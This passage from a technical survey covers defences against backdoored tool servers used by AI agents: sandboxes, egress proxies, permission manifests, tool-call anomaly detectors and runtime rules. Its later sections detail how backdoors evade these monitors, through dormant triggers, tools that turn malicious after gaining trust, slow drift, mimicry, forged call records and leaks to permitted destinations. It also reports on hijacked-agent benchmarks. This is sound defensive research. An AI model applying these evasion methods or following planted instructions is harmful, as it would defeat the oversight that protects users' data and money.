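Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes Nono, an open-source sandbox that also limits permissions to a single call. It relies on Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, and on Seatbelt, its counterpart on Macs. The tool receives a fake credential, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real one in requests to an approved service. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning for a similar design: nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox if the credentials never enter it. An email tool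 with a backdoor could then no longer send the API token to an attacker, but it could still use the token to send an extra email through the proxy.

A monitor can also examine the outgoing data. Help Net Security's *Pipelock* (2026) describes a tool of the same name that puts a proxy between the agent and the internet. The proxy searches traffic for 48 patterns of credentials and account numbers, including encoded ones, and blocks anything it can't scan. This could catch an API key being sent to an unfamiliar server, but not an added blind-copy address, which doesn't resemble a credential. To notice the extra recipient, a monitor would have to read the email request before encryption and compare its recipients with those in the agent's tool call.

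### Where the rules come from

General permissions are too coarse to separate a harmless tool from one with a backdoor. Bühler and colleagues examined 296 popular MCP servers and found that 83 percent needed outgoing network access, 80 percent read environment variables and 74 percent read files. Most servers therefore have the access needed to steal a key and send it away, unless the rules also limit which files they can read and which destinations they can connect to.

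Developers know best what their tools need, but few have written such rules. Bühler and colleagues therefore had language models generate manifests from each server's code and documentation. One model wrote five drafts, and another combined them. The researchers then asked the developers of 96 servers to check the results.

| Developer's response | Share of the 96 manifests |
|---|---|
| No response | 74% |
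| Accepted as correct and complete | 17.7% |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4.2% |
| Still under discussion | 4.2% |

The paper reports an accuracy of 80.9 percent, which matches 17 accepted manifests out of the 21 that developers accepted or rejected. Developers who liked the idea may have been more likely to reply, so the figure is weak evidence about the other servers.

A more informative test compared the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote by hand. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 decisions, or 96 percent, but many of those decisions were easy because most servers need only a few of the possible capabilities. Only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Most of the errors were missing capabilities, which would block a legitimate function rather than give an attacker more access.

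Generating rules from the code can also fail if the code already contains a backdoor, because the model may list what the backdoor needs as requirements of the tool. The security tests avoided this problem for the four servers from the first public collection, because their manifests came from the original, harmless versions. When a tool arrives with a backdoor, somebody has to question requirements that don't fit the tool's purpose, such as a calendar needing to read SSH keys.

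*My Credentials, Please* (2026) infers file permissions from a tool's description and the user's configuration. It uses these permissions to test tools for improper file access, but a company could derive enforcement rules in the same way, and code hidden in the tool would not influence them. The attacker may also have written the description, but a request for unusual access would at least be visible there.

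Rules can also come from recordings of normal use, as in the window method. The recordings must include rare but legitimate actions, such as renewing an expired login, or the monitor will block them later. They must also contain no malicious activity, because a backdoor that acts on every call would become part of the baseline.

Leaving permission decisions to the user is risky. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a blog post for the software company Zuplo. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading closely. A company can reduce the number of requests by having an administrator set the rules once. ToolHive supports this with an approved catalogue of servers and a permission file for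 each container (Help Net Security, *ToolHive*, 2026).

### When an update changes normal behaviour

A legitimate update can look more suspicious than an attack. Suppose a new release of the email tool writes a line to a log file after sending each message. Its system calls are open, read, close, connect, send, recv, close, open, write, close. Three of the eight windows (37.5 percent) are missing from the old baseline, compared with 25 percent for the backdoor that stole a file, so any threshold low enough to catch that backdoor also flags the harmless update.

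Even an update that adds no features can cause this. A new version of a networking library might keep a connection open between emails instead of reconnecting each time, which changes the sequence of calls.

Rules on files and destinations are less sensitive to such changes, because the new library still contacts Postmark. They fail when an update needs a new file or destination, for example if Postmark moves its service to another address. AgentBound blocks anything the rules don't list, so the tool would stop working until somebody changed them. But the blocked action shows the reviewer which file or address the tool tried to reach, whereas a high share of unseen windows gives little indication of what the tool did.

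Automatically replacing the baseline after each update would record a malicious release's behavior as normal. It is safer to run the new release in a sandbox, record the files, programs and network destinations it uses, compare them with those of the old release, and have a reviewer approve the differences before changing the rules.

The reviewer can also test new rules without enforcing them. Shirudo, an open-source system that OpenAI and Cisco introduced to protect unpatched Linux services, lets operators observe how a protection would affect a program before they turn on blocking. The same approach would show which legitimate calls a stricter rule would block. The old rules should stay in force during the trial, because a monitor that only observes would not stop a theft.

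### Remote tool servers

A remote tool makes its system calls on the provider's machine. A monitor on the user's computer can record that the agent application connected to the provider and exchanged data with it, but not which files the server opened or where the server sent the data next. An egress allowlist on the user's side can only permit or block the provider as a whole.

Some tools run partly on the user's machine and partly elsewhere. Postmark's server runs on the user's machine, but the delivery service it contacts does not. A local monitor can watch the server and its connection to the delivery service, but not what happens inside that service.

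A provider can monitor its own servers and share the logs with customers. This helps against an outsider who has replaced the tool, but a dishonest provider can leave events out. If the provider offers remote attestation, and the measurement covers both the monitor and its rules, it could show that the server loaded an approved monitor. Without such evidence, the user can limit the damage only by restricting what the agent sends, for instance by giving a remote translation tool one paragraph instead of a whole contract.

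## Detecting anomalous sequences of tool calls

For a remote tool, the calls and replies are the only evidence the user has. Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) point out in *ChainWatch* that the Model Context Protocol doesn't require anyone to log these, so a company that wants a record has to create one. A gateway between the agent and its tools can log each call's tool name, inputs, response and position in the session (one run of the agent on a task).

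A detector can then look for three kinds of anomaly in the log.

| Anomaly | Normal session | Anomalous session |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual order** | A security agent analyses a program's code, checks its findings against the running program, and writes a report | The agent writes the report before checking its findings |
| **Unusual combination** | An office agent reads files to answer questions, and sends emails about meetings | The agent reads a confidential file and emails the contents to a stranger |
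| **Usual order, inconsistent content** | A purchasing agent sends a request for a laptop to the equipment division | The agent sends a request for a supplier audit, which is a service, to the equipment division |

The security and purchasing examples come from Liu and colleagues. The office example follows one in Zavrak (2026), *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. Neither call in it is suspicious by itself, so a filter that examined one call at a time could let both through. An anomaly isn't proof of an attack, because the agent may have made a mistake or the user may have asked for something new.

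### Learning an agent's normal workflow

Liu and colleagues built TraceAegis, which learns from sessions known to be normal. Their clinic agent has tools for symptom keywords and recommendations, plus 18 tools that each return one department's checklist for patients. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs two checklists, and the agent may fetch them in either order.

1. TraceAegis gives every tool a level, based on the earliest position at which the tool appears in any normal session. The keyword tool is on level 1 and the recommendation tool on level 2. Orthopaedics and psychiatry are both on level 3, because each directly follows the recommendation in some session.
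2. It splits each session into execution units, which contain one tool from each level. The ankle patient's session becomes two units, keywords–recommendation–orthopaedics and keywords–recommendation–psychiatry.
3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules for the same sequence of tools, so that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics.
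4. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis splits it in the same way and flags it if any unit is missing from the normal sessions.
5. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether the session's content fits the rules.

TraceAegis needs much less normal data because of these units. A patient can visit two of the 18 departments in 306 ways, counting order, but these visits contain only 18 different units. A fixed window over the calls, like the one used for system calls, could flag a new pair of departments as suspicious.

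Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for a purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal sessions contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with content that didn't fit, such as a patient with back pain whom the recommendation tool sent to psychiatry. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-V3:

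| | Clinic | Purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| **Unfamiliar sequences caught** | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| **Inconsistent content caught** | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
| **F1 score** | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| **F1 score of the same model without TraceAegis** | 0.850 | 0.842 |

The paper's introduction gives F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96 but swaps the two settings. The reported accuracy fits a test on 300 normal sessions rather than all 1,300. If so, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 normal sessions in the clinic (3.3 percent) and 21 in purchasing (7 percent).

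The levels contributed more than the content rules. Without the levels, the clinic F1 score fell to 0.756, because the language model had to write rules for whole sessions and mixed up visits to different departments. Without the content rules, the score fell only to 0.908.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's red team, employees who attack its systems to test them, planted instructions and altered the agent's workflow. In one attack, a configuration file from a public repository changed the settings so that the agent wrote its report too early. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3 percent). The agent was a production system, but the red team ran the attacks in an authorized sandbox. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal sessions TraceAegis flagged.

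All three agents follow a nearly fixed workflow. The levels are less useful for an agent that repeats steps, such as a coding agent that edits a file, runs the tests and edits the file again. Editing comes both before and after testing, so the algorithm puts both tools on the same level and doesn't restrict their order.

The content check has a weakness too. Its instructions tell the language model to accept extra items, and to treat two sets of conditions as matching if at least one pair of items has a similar meaning. This prevents a false alarm when a patient mentions an irrelevant symptom, but a similar check on an email agent might accept a message to the right person with a stranger added as a recipient.

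### Classifying sessions by their content

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal and attacked sessions. Zavrak trained several classifiers on RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. The attacks changed a tool call's inputs, its response, or both.

He represented each session as a graph, with one node for every call. Some edges connect consecutive calls. Others connect two calls when text from the first one's response reappears in the second one's inputs, as it would if an agent read a file and emailed its contents. Zavrak compared two kinds of information about each call:

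- **Metadata** consists of the tool's name, a number computed from the inputs, and the length of the response.
- **Content** consists of embeddings of the inputs and the response. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists.

| Information | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 0.640 |
| Content | The same graph neural network | 0.917 |
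| Content | Another graph neural network (GAT) | 0.891 |
| Content | Neural network without the graph | 0.896 |
| Content | Many decision trees combined (XGBoost) | 0.975 |

The decision trees were the most accurate detector in the study, even though they had no information about the order of the calls. They received only the average and the maximum of the embeddings in each session. This result makes sense for RAS-Eval, where the attacks mostly change what the calls contain rather than which tools the agent uses. Order could still help detect attacks that rearrange a workflow.

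One of the graph networks caught 87 percent of attacks that changed both inputs and responses, 82 percent of those that changed only responses, but just 36.8 percent of those that changed only inputs. The input-only attacks often replaced a single value, such as a file path, which hardly alters the meaning of the text. The 36.8 percent figure is imprecise because it comes from 57 sessions in one training run, but it suggests that a changed account number or email address would be hard to detect this way.

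How the benchmark was built may also partly explain the high scores. Eight language models produced the normal sessions, but only one, glm-4-flash, produced the attacked ones. As Zavrak acknowledges, a classifier that reads content could have partly learned to recognize that model's writing. On ATBench, a second benchmark with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

A company that wants to use such a classifier has to log the full text of calls and responses, because metadata alone gave such weak results. The log will contain confidential material and need strong protection, as the break-in at Cursor showed.

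### Tests with familiar tasks, tools and phrases

Zavrak also found a fault in how researchers commonly test these detectors. RAS-Eval has 80 tasks, and each produced many sessions. If researchers divide the sessions at random into a training set and a test set, most tasks end up in both. The classifier can then score well by recognizing tasks. For example, if the attacked sessions of a calendar task often contain the same substituted input, the classifier can memorize the number computed from that input and look for it in the test set.

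To measure the effect, Zavrak compared a random division with one in which no task appeared in both sets.

| Information | AUROC with shared tasks | AUROC with separate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Metadata** | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| **Content** | 0.992 | 0.891 |

The metadata detector looked good enough to use when its training and test data shared tasks, but it was much closer to guessing on new tasks, which a company's agents get every day.

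Agents get new tools that a detector may not have seen in training. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic sessions, and then hid some or all of the tool names during testing. A neural network that read the sequence of tool names had an AUROC of 0.936 with every name visible and 0.674 with every name hidden. With about half the names hidden, it no longer outperformed simpler detectors. Hiding some names at random during training as well raised the AUROC with every name hidden to 0.794.

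Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than guessing on AgentDojo, another benchmark of attacks on agents, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same kinds of detectors reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so AgentDojo's difficulty alone doesn't explain the poor results.

The best of these scores probably reflect repeated wording in the benchmark's attacks rather than an ability to recognize a hijacked agent. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6 percent of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and in none of the normal ones. A program that only searched for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998 on this benchmark, but it would miss attacks worded differently.

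AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did much better on unfamiliar data. It shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and has the model decide whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. Without training on either benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. This score may be slightly high, because Meta had evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo before releasing them. AlignmentCheck also doesn't read the tools' responses, so it can't detect a false answer from a backdoored tool unless the agent then does something strange.

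### Rules written in advance

A company with no examples of attacks can write down what its agents must not do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach by replaying recorded sessions through MonPoly, an existing program that checks event logs against logical rules.

The researchers began with five general rules, which require an agent to have approval before it deletes something, switches off a protection, makes a payment, sends data out, or changes a setting or device. They applied the rules to AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in text the agent reads, and to STAC, a set of 483 attacks that build up to a harmful action through calls that look harmless.

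| Sessions | Flagged by the five rules |
|---|---|
| **STAC attacks** | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| **Successful AgentDojo attacks** | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| **Normal AgentDojo sessions** | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The rules flagged so many normal sessions because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. The user gives one instruction at the start and cannot confirm actions later, so the rules flagged every action of the listed kinds. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of normal sessions.

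They might work better in applications that ask the user to confirm important actions. In τ-bench, a benchmark with such conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5 percent of sessions. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

A more specific rule can separate sessions that contain the same calls. Suppose a banking agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the normal session, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attacked session, it pays an account number that appears only in the text of an email. This rule distinguishes the two:

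$$\Box\,\forall p\,\bigl(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)\bigr)$$

- $\Box$ means that the rule applies at every point in the session.
- $\forall p$ means that it applies to every payee $p$.
- $\text{transfer}(p)$ is true when the agent sends money to $p$.
- $\blacklozenge\,\text{known}(p)$ is true if $p$ has already appeared in a sender or recipient field of the account records.

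In words, the agent may pay only accounts that the records already show.

The specific rule flagged 24 percent of normal banking sessions, compared with 44 percent for the general rule on payments. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70 percent instead of 79.2 percent. This comparison included only 25 normal sessions, but a larger one with 700 sessions from many models gave similar results. There, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

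The rule still blocks the first payment to any new supplier, and an attacker may be able to forge entries in the record it relies on. It covers only payments, so a company would need further rules for emails, files and everything else its agents handle. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule for email that flags recipients who aren't in the user's directory or calendar. It lowered false alarms from 15.2 to 10.9 percent of normal sessions, but it also lowered detection from 42.5 to 39.2 percent.

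The same logic can express time limits, for instance that an agent may export data only within 24 hours of the user's consent. The researchers could test such limits only on logs they wrote themselves, because none of the three attack benchmarks they examined records when each call happened.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

Attacks make up a large share of these tests but should be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a month and attackers interfere with 10 of them. Suppose also that the company's detector catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sessions.

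$$\text{true alarms} = 0.90 \times 10 = 9$$

$$\text{false alarms} = 0.01 \times 99{,}990 \approx 1{,}000$$

Fewer than one alarm in 100 comes from a real attack. The published detectors would do worse, because their false-positive rates are higher. The next table applies their measured rates to the same 100,000 sessions, but it can't be used to rank the detectors because each was tested on different attacks.

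| Detector and test | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TraceAegis, clinic** | 96.3% | 3.3% | 10 | 3,300 |
| **AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo** | 88.3% | 3.8% | 9 | 3,800 |
| **Decision trees, RAS-Eval** | 92.7% | 7.1% | 9 | 7,100 |
| **Five general rules, AgentDojo** | 70.1% | 29.3% | 7 | 29,300 |

The detector with a 90 percent detection rate would need a false-positive rate of about 0.009 percent, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless sessions, for half of its alarms to be real. None of these tests included more than a few hundred harmless sessions, which is too few to measure such a low rate.

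Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for anomalous tool-call sequences and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test cases. None varied this share. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alarms for every true one when 2 percent of sessions were attacks.

The share of that detector's alarms that were real also depended on the kind of harmless sessions in the test. It was 11.7 percent when all of them were ordinary and 3.9 percent when all of them were designed to be hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work can therefore expect more false alarms than a detector produces on a benchmark.

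Counting alarms by tool could make a weak detector more useful against a backdoor. Suppose 2,000 of the sessions use one search tool, and the detector from the first example wrongly flags about 20 of them each month. If a malicious update then corrupts the answers in 100 sessions and the detector catches 90, the tool's monthly count rises from about 20 to more than 100. No single alarm is convincing, but the jump after an update gives a reviewer good reason to examine the new release. Counting alarms wouldn't help with a backdoor that acts only once or twice.

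### Backdoors that change nothing in the record

In all of these tests, the attack changed the log because the agent called a different tool, used different inputs or received a different response. A backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp leaves the log unchanged, so none of the detection rates above apply to it.

The results are more relevant to a backdoor that gives the agent false answers. Zavrak's graph network caught 82 percent of the RAS-Eval attacks that changed only the responses. The clinic test included a recommendation tool that named the wrong department, but the rules could catch this only because the correct department follows from the symptoms. If a search tool leaves out one result, the rest of the session may contain nothing that reveals the omission.

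*TrustShiftProbe* (2026) studies tool servers that behave well until users trust them, then misbehave. Its defence, SHIELD, uses a server's early responses to learn what is normal and compares later responses with them. Unlike ProbeID, it doesn't send test inputs or need a trusted copy of the tool. The method suits cases where an update turns a harmless tool malicious. Like ProbeID, however, SHIELD would accept responses that were already corrupted when it first recorded them.

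### Stopping a call or reviewing it afterwards

A detector can prevent harm only if it classifies the sequence before the harmful call runs and the gateway waits for the result.

| Detector | When it judges | Can it stop the harmful call? |
|---|---|---|
| **TraceAegis** | After the session | No |
| **Zavrak's classifiers** | After the session | No, because they need the complete session |
| **Rules of Kekatos and colleagues** | At each call | Possibly, but the researchers tested them only on recordings |
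| **AlignmentCheck** | At each action | Possibly, but Abbasi and colleagues tested it only on recordings |
| **SHIELD** | When a response arrives | No, because the tool has already run |
| **ChainWatch** | Before each call | It would, but nobody has built it yet |

Some other systems act during the session. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a detector that halts the agent before its next step so that it can return to the step that went wrong. The detector looks for the agent's own mistakes, such as invented inputs and endless loops, rather than attacks. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the Model Context Protocol, lists MCP Defender, a tool that monitors and blocks malicious traffic in Cursor, Claude, VS Code and Windsurf.

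Kekatos and colleagues measured how early their general rules would have raised an alarm. Of the successful AgentDojo attacks, 52.4 percent broke a rule before the final harmful call, and another 17.7 percent first broke one with that call. A gateway that held every call until it had been checked could therefore have intervened in 70 percent of the attacks, while one that checked calls only after passing them on could have intervened in time in about half. The difference was greater for STAC, where the harmful step comes last. Only 11.8 percent of those attacks broke a rule before the last call, and another 61.5 percent first broke one with the last call.

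A false alarm also does more harm when the detector blocks calls, because it interrupts somebody's work instead of adding to a reviewer's list. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules' false-alarm rate acceptable for choosing sessions for human review, but not for blocking.

Narayan and colleagues propose ChainWatch, which would block some patterns of tool calls and only warn about others. It would estimate from the last ten calls how far an attack had progressed. If an agent read sensitive data and then tried to send it over the network within five calls, ChainWatch would block the network call. It would also block late changes to an agent's configuration. For weaker signs, such as sensitive data moving between several servers, it would only send a warning. The researchers have only traced five published attacks through the design by hand, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

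A company could apply the same idea with the payee rule. The gateway would hold a payment to an unfamiliar account until the user confirmed the account number, and let payments to known suppliers through. Confirming a few new payees each month is a small inconvenience compared with losing a payment the bank can't reverse.

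## How backdoors evade runtime monitors, and what limits them

An attacker who can't switch off a monitor can still write a backdoor that does not trigger it. Monitoring processes and tool calls works only if a tool's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour, malicious activity looks unusual, the record of calls is true, and data sent to an approved destination is data the user meant to send there. Researchers have tested attacks that violate each of these conditions and have proposed countermeasures, though the evidence for some of these countermeasures is thin.

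### Backdoors that wait until users trust the tool

A backdoor can stay inactive for a tool's first calls or first months, so that every test and baseline contains only normal behaviour. Deadbugz, for example, changed its tool descriptions after three calls. Short tests often miss such backdoors. Aun and colleagues ran a three-call test with decoy data on 52 releases that contained hidden code, and it flagged only 28. The releases it missed included some that stay dormant at first and some that wait for a particular marker in a document.

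*TrustShiftProbe* measured how agents cope with a server that turns malicious partway through a session. The server returns its honest response $r_t$ to each call $t$ until call number $N$, and an altered response $A(r_t)$ from then on:

$$\tilde{r}_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } t < N \\ A(r_t) & \text{if } t \ge N \end{cases}$$

The switch depends only on the number of calls, so a filter that searches the user's requests for suspicious content has nothing to find.

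The researchers ran six models on 360 tasks in financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and managing code repositories, with up to 15 tool calls per session. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the altered response in its final answer without flagging the manipulation, and left out sessions in which the agent never received an altered response. The attacks succeeded in 69.5 percent of the remaining sessions, with rates from 60.2 percent for GPT-5 to 74.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

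The paper concludes that agents accept the false data later because of the honest phase. Its results don't establish this, because it reports no comparison with a server that altered its responses from the first call. Agents may believe whatever a tool returns. The delay does give the attacker a clean record during any review that ends before call $N$.

SHIELD, the paper's defence, checks each response in up to three ways before the agent receives it.

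1. A quick scan looks for signs such as an empty result where earlier ones had content, or a response that doesn't mention the requested item.
2. A statistical check compares the response with earlier ones in the session. It flags numbers far outside their usual range, fields that have appeared or disappeared, and unusual numbers of records.
3. A language model compares the response with an early one and with the task.

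The second check produced most of the detections. SHIELD lowered the attacks' overall success rate from 69.5 to 42.7 percent, but its effect depended heavily on what the server did.

| What the server did after the switch | Success without SHIELD | Success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversed the meaning of a result** | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| **Changed values gradually** | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| **Removed instructions for handling private data** | 90.8% | 43.1% |
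| **Returned real data about the wrong item** | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| **Withheld the data** | 94–100%, depending on the model | 94–100% |
| **Tried to make the agent reveal local secrets** | 5–11% | 3–11% |

Real data about the wrong item, such as another company's share price from a finance tool, is hard to detect because it has the usual format and plausible values. When the server withholds data, SHIELD can detect the gap and stop the agent from retrying endlessly, but it can't supply the missing data, so the task still fails.

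The low success rates in the last row offer limited reassurance because those attacks needed the model to comply, and the models mostly refused. The experiments didn't cover backdoors in a tool's own code, which can send a secret without involving the model.

SHIELD also wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of harmless calls, a rate the paper calls low. If false alarms were independent, a session with 15 harmless calls would have about a 70 percent chance of at least one ($1 - 0.923^{15}$). In practice, false alarms may cluster in certain tools, which would leave more sessions without any.

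SHIELD learns its baseline during the session, so it can expose a malicious server that behaves honestly at first by comparing its later behavior with that baseline. ProbeID, the system of Chen and colleagues, records a server's answers at approval, so it can also detect a server that returns false data from the first call of a session. With 32 random probes and an exact comparison of answers, ProbeID accepted malicious replacements in 0.6 percent of trials, excluding two tools whose false answers no stored probe could reveal.

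A correct answer to a probe shows only that the tool hasn't switched to malicious behavior yet. The application therefore has to repeat the check while the tool is in use, within the session it is protecting.

### Slow changes that a retrained baseline absorbs

Legitimate tools change, so a monitor's operators may retrain its baseline on recent behaviour to reduce false alarms. An attacker can exploit this by changing a tool's behaviour slowly enough that the baseline changes with it.

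Suppose a backdoor in a price-lookup tool raises every price by 1 percent a week, and the monitor raises an alarm at a difference of more than 10 percent. If the monitor compares each week's prices with those from four weeks earlier, it always finds the same small difference:

$$1.01^4 - 1 \approx 4.1\%$$

After a year, the prices are 68 percent too high and the monitor still hasn't raised an alarm. A monitor that compares current prices with those recorded at approval raises an alarm in the tenth week, when the difference reaches 10.5 percent.

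Real prices also change, so the fixed record would eventually cause false alarms. The record works best for answers that should never change, such as unit conversions or last year's closing prices. For other answers, a company can keep the original baseline alongside the current one and have a reviewer compare them before each retraining. Comparing only with the previous baseline would miss changes that accumulate over several retrainings.

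No experiment has yet shown how well this works for agent tools. *TrustShiftProbe* included gradual changes, but only within sessions of at most 15 calls. The paper acknowledges that a patient attacker could keep each step below SHIELD's thresholds, and leaves testing this to future work.

### Attacks that resemble normal activity

Even with a perfect baseline, an anomaly detector can miss an attack that looks like the behaviour in that baseline. Wagner and Soto named this kind of evasion in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They developed a method for judging how well a monitor resists imitation, used it to break one published system, and demonstrated an attack on a working implementation.

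*Learning Execution Contexts from System Call Distributions for Intrusion Detection* (2015) shows that an attack can usually evade a monitor if it imitates normal behaviour closely enough. The monitor counts how often a program makes each kind of system call during one execution and compares the counts with those of normal executions. It always caught one attack that sent data over the web, even though the attack added only two system calls. The researchers then used their knowledge of the monitor to tailor an attack to a legitimate execution, and the monitor caught it in only 1 percent of cases. They argue that many attacks can't match normal behaviour so closely.

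Some newer monitors keep more detailed records, building a graph of which processes used which files and network connections, and look for unusual patterns in it. *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, by Goyal, Han and colleagues, found that attackers can still evade these monitors by imitating normal activity. *MirGuard* (2025) proposes a graph-based detector designed to withstand such manipulation.

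The developer of a malicious tool can imitate normal activity more easily than most intruders can, because the developer decides what the tool normally does. An intruder has to work around the existing behavior of someone else's program. If the tool's harmless releases already read many files and contact many servers, those actions will be in the monitor's baseline before the attack begins.

Normal behavior would be harder for a backdoor to imitate if the monitor recorded which files and addresses a tool uses as well as the order of its system calls, because an attack would have to match all of these. But a monitor that checks more details will also flag more harmless variations, and a company that can't keep up with the alarms may start to ignore them.

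Fixed permissions are a firmer limit because they apply whether or not an action looks unusual. The damage from an undetected attack therefore depends largely on how narrow those permissions are.

Rules about tool calls can restrict agents in a similar way, but only for the actions they cover. Kekatos and colleagues' five general rules did not flag the final harmful step in 136 of the 483 STAC attacks, because that step belonged to none of the five classes of action the rules cover. Some of these attacks ended with a change to a calendar or a spam filter, which an office agent may also need to make for legitimate reasons. A company could write more rules, but these would cause more interruptions.

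### Forged entries in the call record

A rule that relies on an agent's history can fail if an attacker can write into that history. The payee and email rules of Kekatos and colleagues check earlier tool results for known accounts and contacts, and attackers can influence some of those results.

The researchers added one line to each of a set of attacked sessions that the rules had flagged. The line looked like a genuine record of the attacker's account or address. The payee rule then allowed 94 percent of the 403 payments it had flagged, and the email rule allowed 99 percent of 203 messages. When the line mentioned the attacker in ordinary prose, neither rule changed any verdicts. The rules relied on the format of the text without checking where it came from.

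The fix was to count an account number or address as known only if it came back in response to a lookup that the agent had actually made. The forged lines didn't answer any such lookup, so the share of flagged sessions that they could get past the rules fell to zero. The revised rules caught as many attacks and flagged as many harmless sessions as before.

The original and revised rules would have scored the same on a test without forged records, so a company comparing them on an ordinary benchmark would have had no reason to prefer the safer one.

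The experiment covered one family of forgeries. Kekatos and colleagues say the revised rules don't protect against an attacker who can forge a matching lookup or who has compromised the tool that answers it. The second limitation is serious for backdoored tools, because a backdoored contacts tool can return a false entry in response to a real call, and that entry passes the check.

To close that gap, the company must get the information from a source the suspected tool can't write to, such as a supplier list that only the accounts department can edit. Kekatos and colleagues also propose that a contact should count as known only if it predates the session, that an approval should apply to one exact payee and amount, and that the user should confirm every new payee. They couldn't test these proposals because the recorded sessions didn't contain the necessary information.

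Even a genuine record of a tool's replies shows only what the tool returned, not what it did. When an action has an outside effect, the company can compare the tool calls with the records of the service that carried out the action, such as the email logs in the postmark-mcp case.

### Leaks through permitted destinations

An egress allowlist doesn't check what a tool sends to permitted destinations. Aun and colleagues measured the effect of this gap using 91 variants of a note-reading tool, with hidden functions written by a language model. They kept only variants that returned the same output as the clean tool and leaked data when nothing stopped them.

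| Where the variant sent the data | Variants | Stopped by an egress allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| **A server belonging to the attacker** | 71 | 71 |
| **A destination on the allowlist** | 20 | 0 |

The allowlist stopped 78 percent of the variants overall, but that figure depends on how many of each kind the researchers generated. It doesn't show how often real attackers use permitted destinations.

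The researchers also tried such a leak on Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic. Their example was a tool that sends scanned documents to an outside service for text recognition. Company policy allows the service to receive financial documents but not personnel records.

During the session, the tool processed personnel documents and later sent an invoice to the service. A backdoored release kept data from the earlier calls and included it in the invoice request. MCPGuard-Dynamic allowed the leak in all three trials of each of its seven configurations, even when it reapplied its rules to every call. The same process kept running between calls, with its memory intact, and the policy permitted the destination.

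Aun and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in MCPGuard-Dynamic, since they claim only that it controls where a process may connect, not which documents it sends. They count a leak whenever data reaches a service that isn't allowed to have it. An outside attacker gains only if they can read the leaked data, for instance because they run the service or have an account with it.

### Germline execution

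Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which limits the data that each running copy of a tool receives. A copy that can contact a destination never holds data the destination isn't allowed to see, so the system doesn't need to recognize malicious code.

The company first labels its data, for example as "finance" or "HR", and decides which labels each destination may receive. Suppose the agent asks the text-recognition tool to process an invoice and gives it a salary sheet for reference. The agent is allowed to see both documents, but the outside service is allowed to see only the invoice.

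1. When the user installs the tool, the system starts it in a confined process that loads the code but never receives user data. This process is the germline.
2. When the agent calls the tool, a trusted program called the broker works out which documents each destination may see. It uses the labels and the tool's declared destinations, without reading the documents.
3. The broker checks that the germline still contains no user data, and makes a disposable copy of it.
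4. This copy receives the invoice and only the name of the salary sheet. It has no network connection of its own, so it passes its request to the broker, which sends it to the service. The broker then destroys the copy.
5. A second copy receives both documents and prepares the result for the agent. If it also tries to contact the service, the broker compares its request with the one already sent but doesn't deliver it. If they match, the copy receives the service's earlier reply.
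6. The broker returns the result to the agent and destroys the second copy.

A backdoor in the first copy has only the invoice to send. A backdoor in the second copy could add the salary sheet to a request, but the broker wouldn't deliver that request. Neither copy has data from earlier calls, because both start from the clean germline.

If several destinations are allowed to see the same data and have the same permissions, one copy can serve them all. A tool loses any data held only in its own memory after each call. Tools that need to keep data between calls can store it through the broker, which has separate stores for different permission levels.

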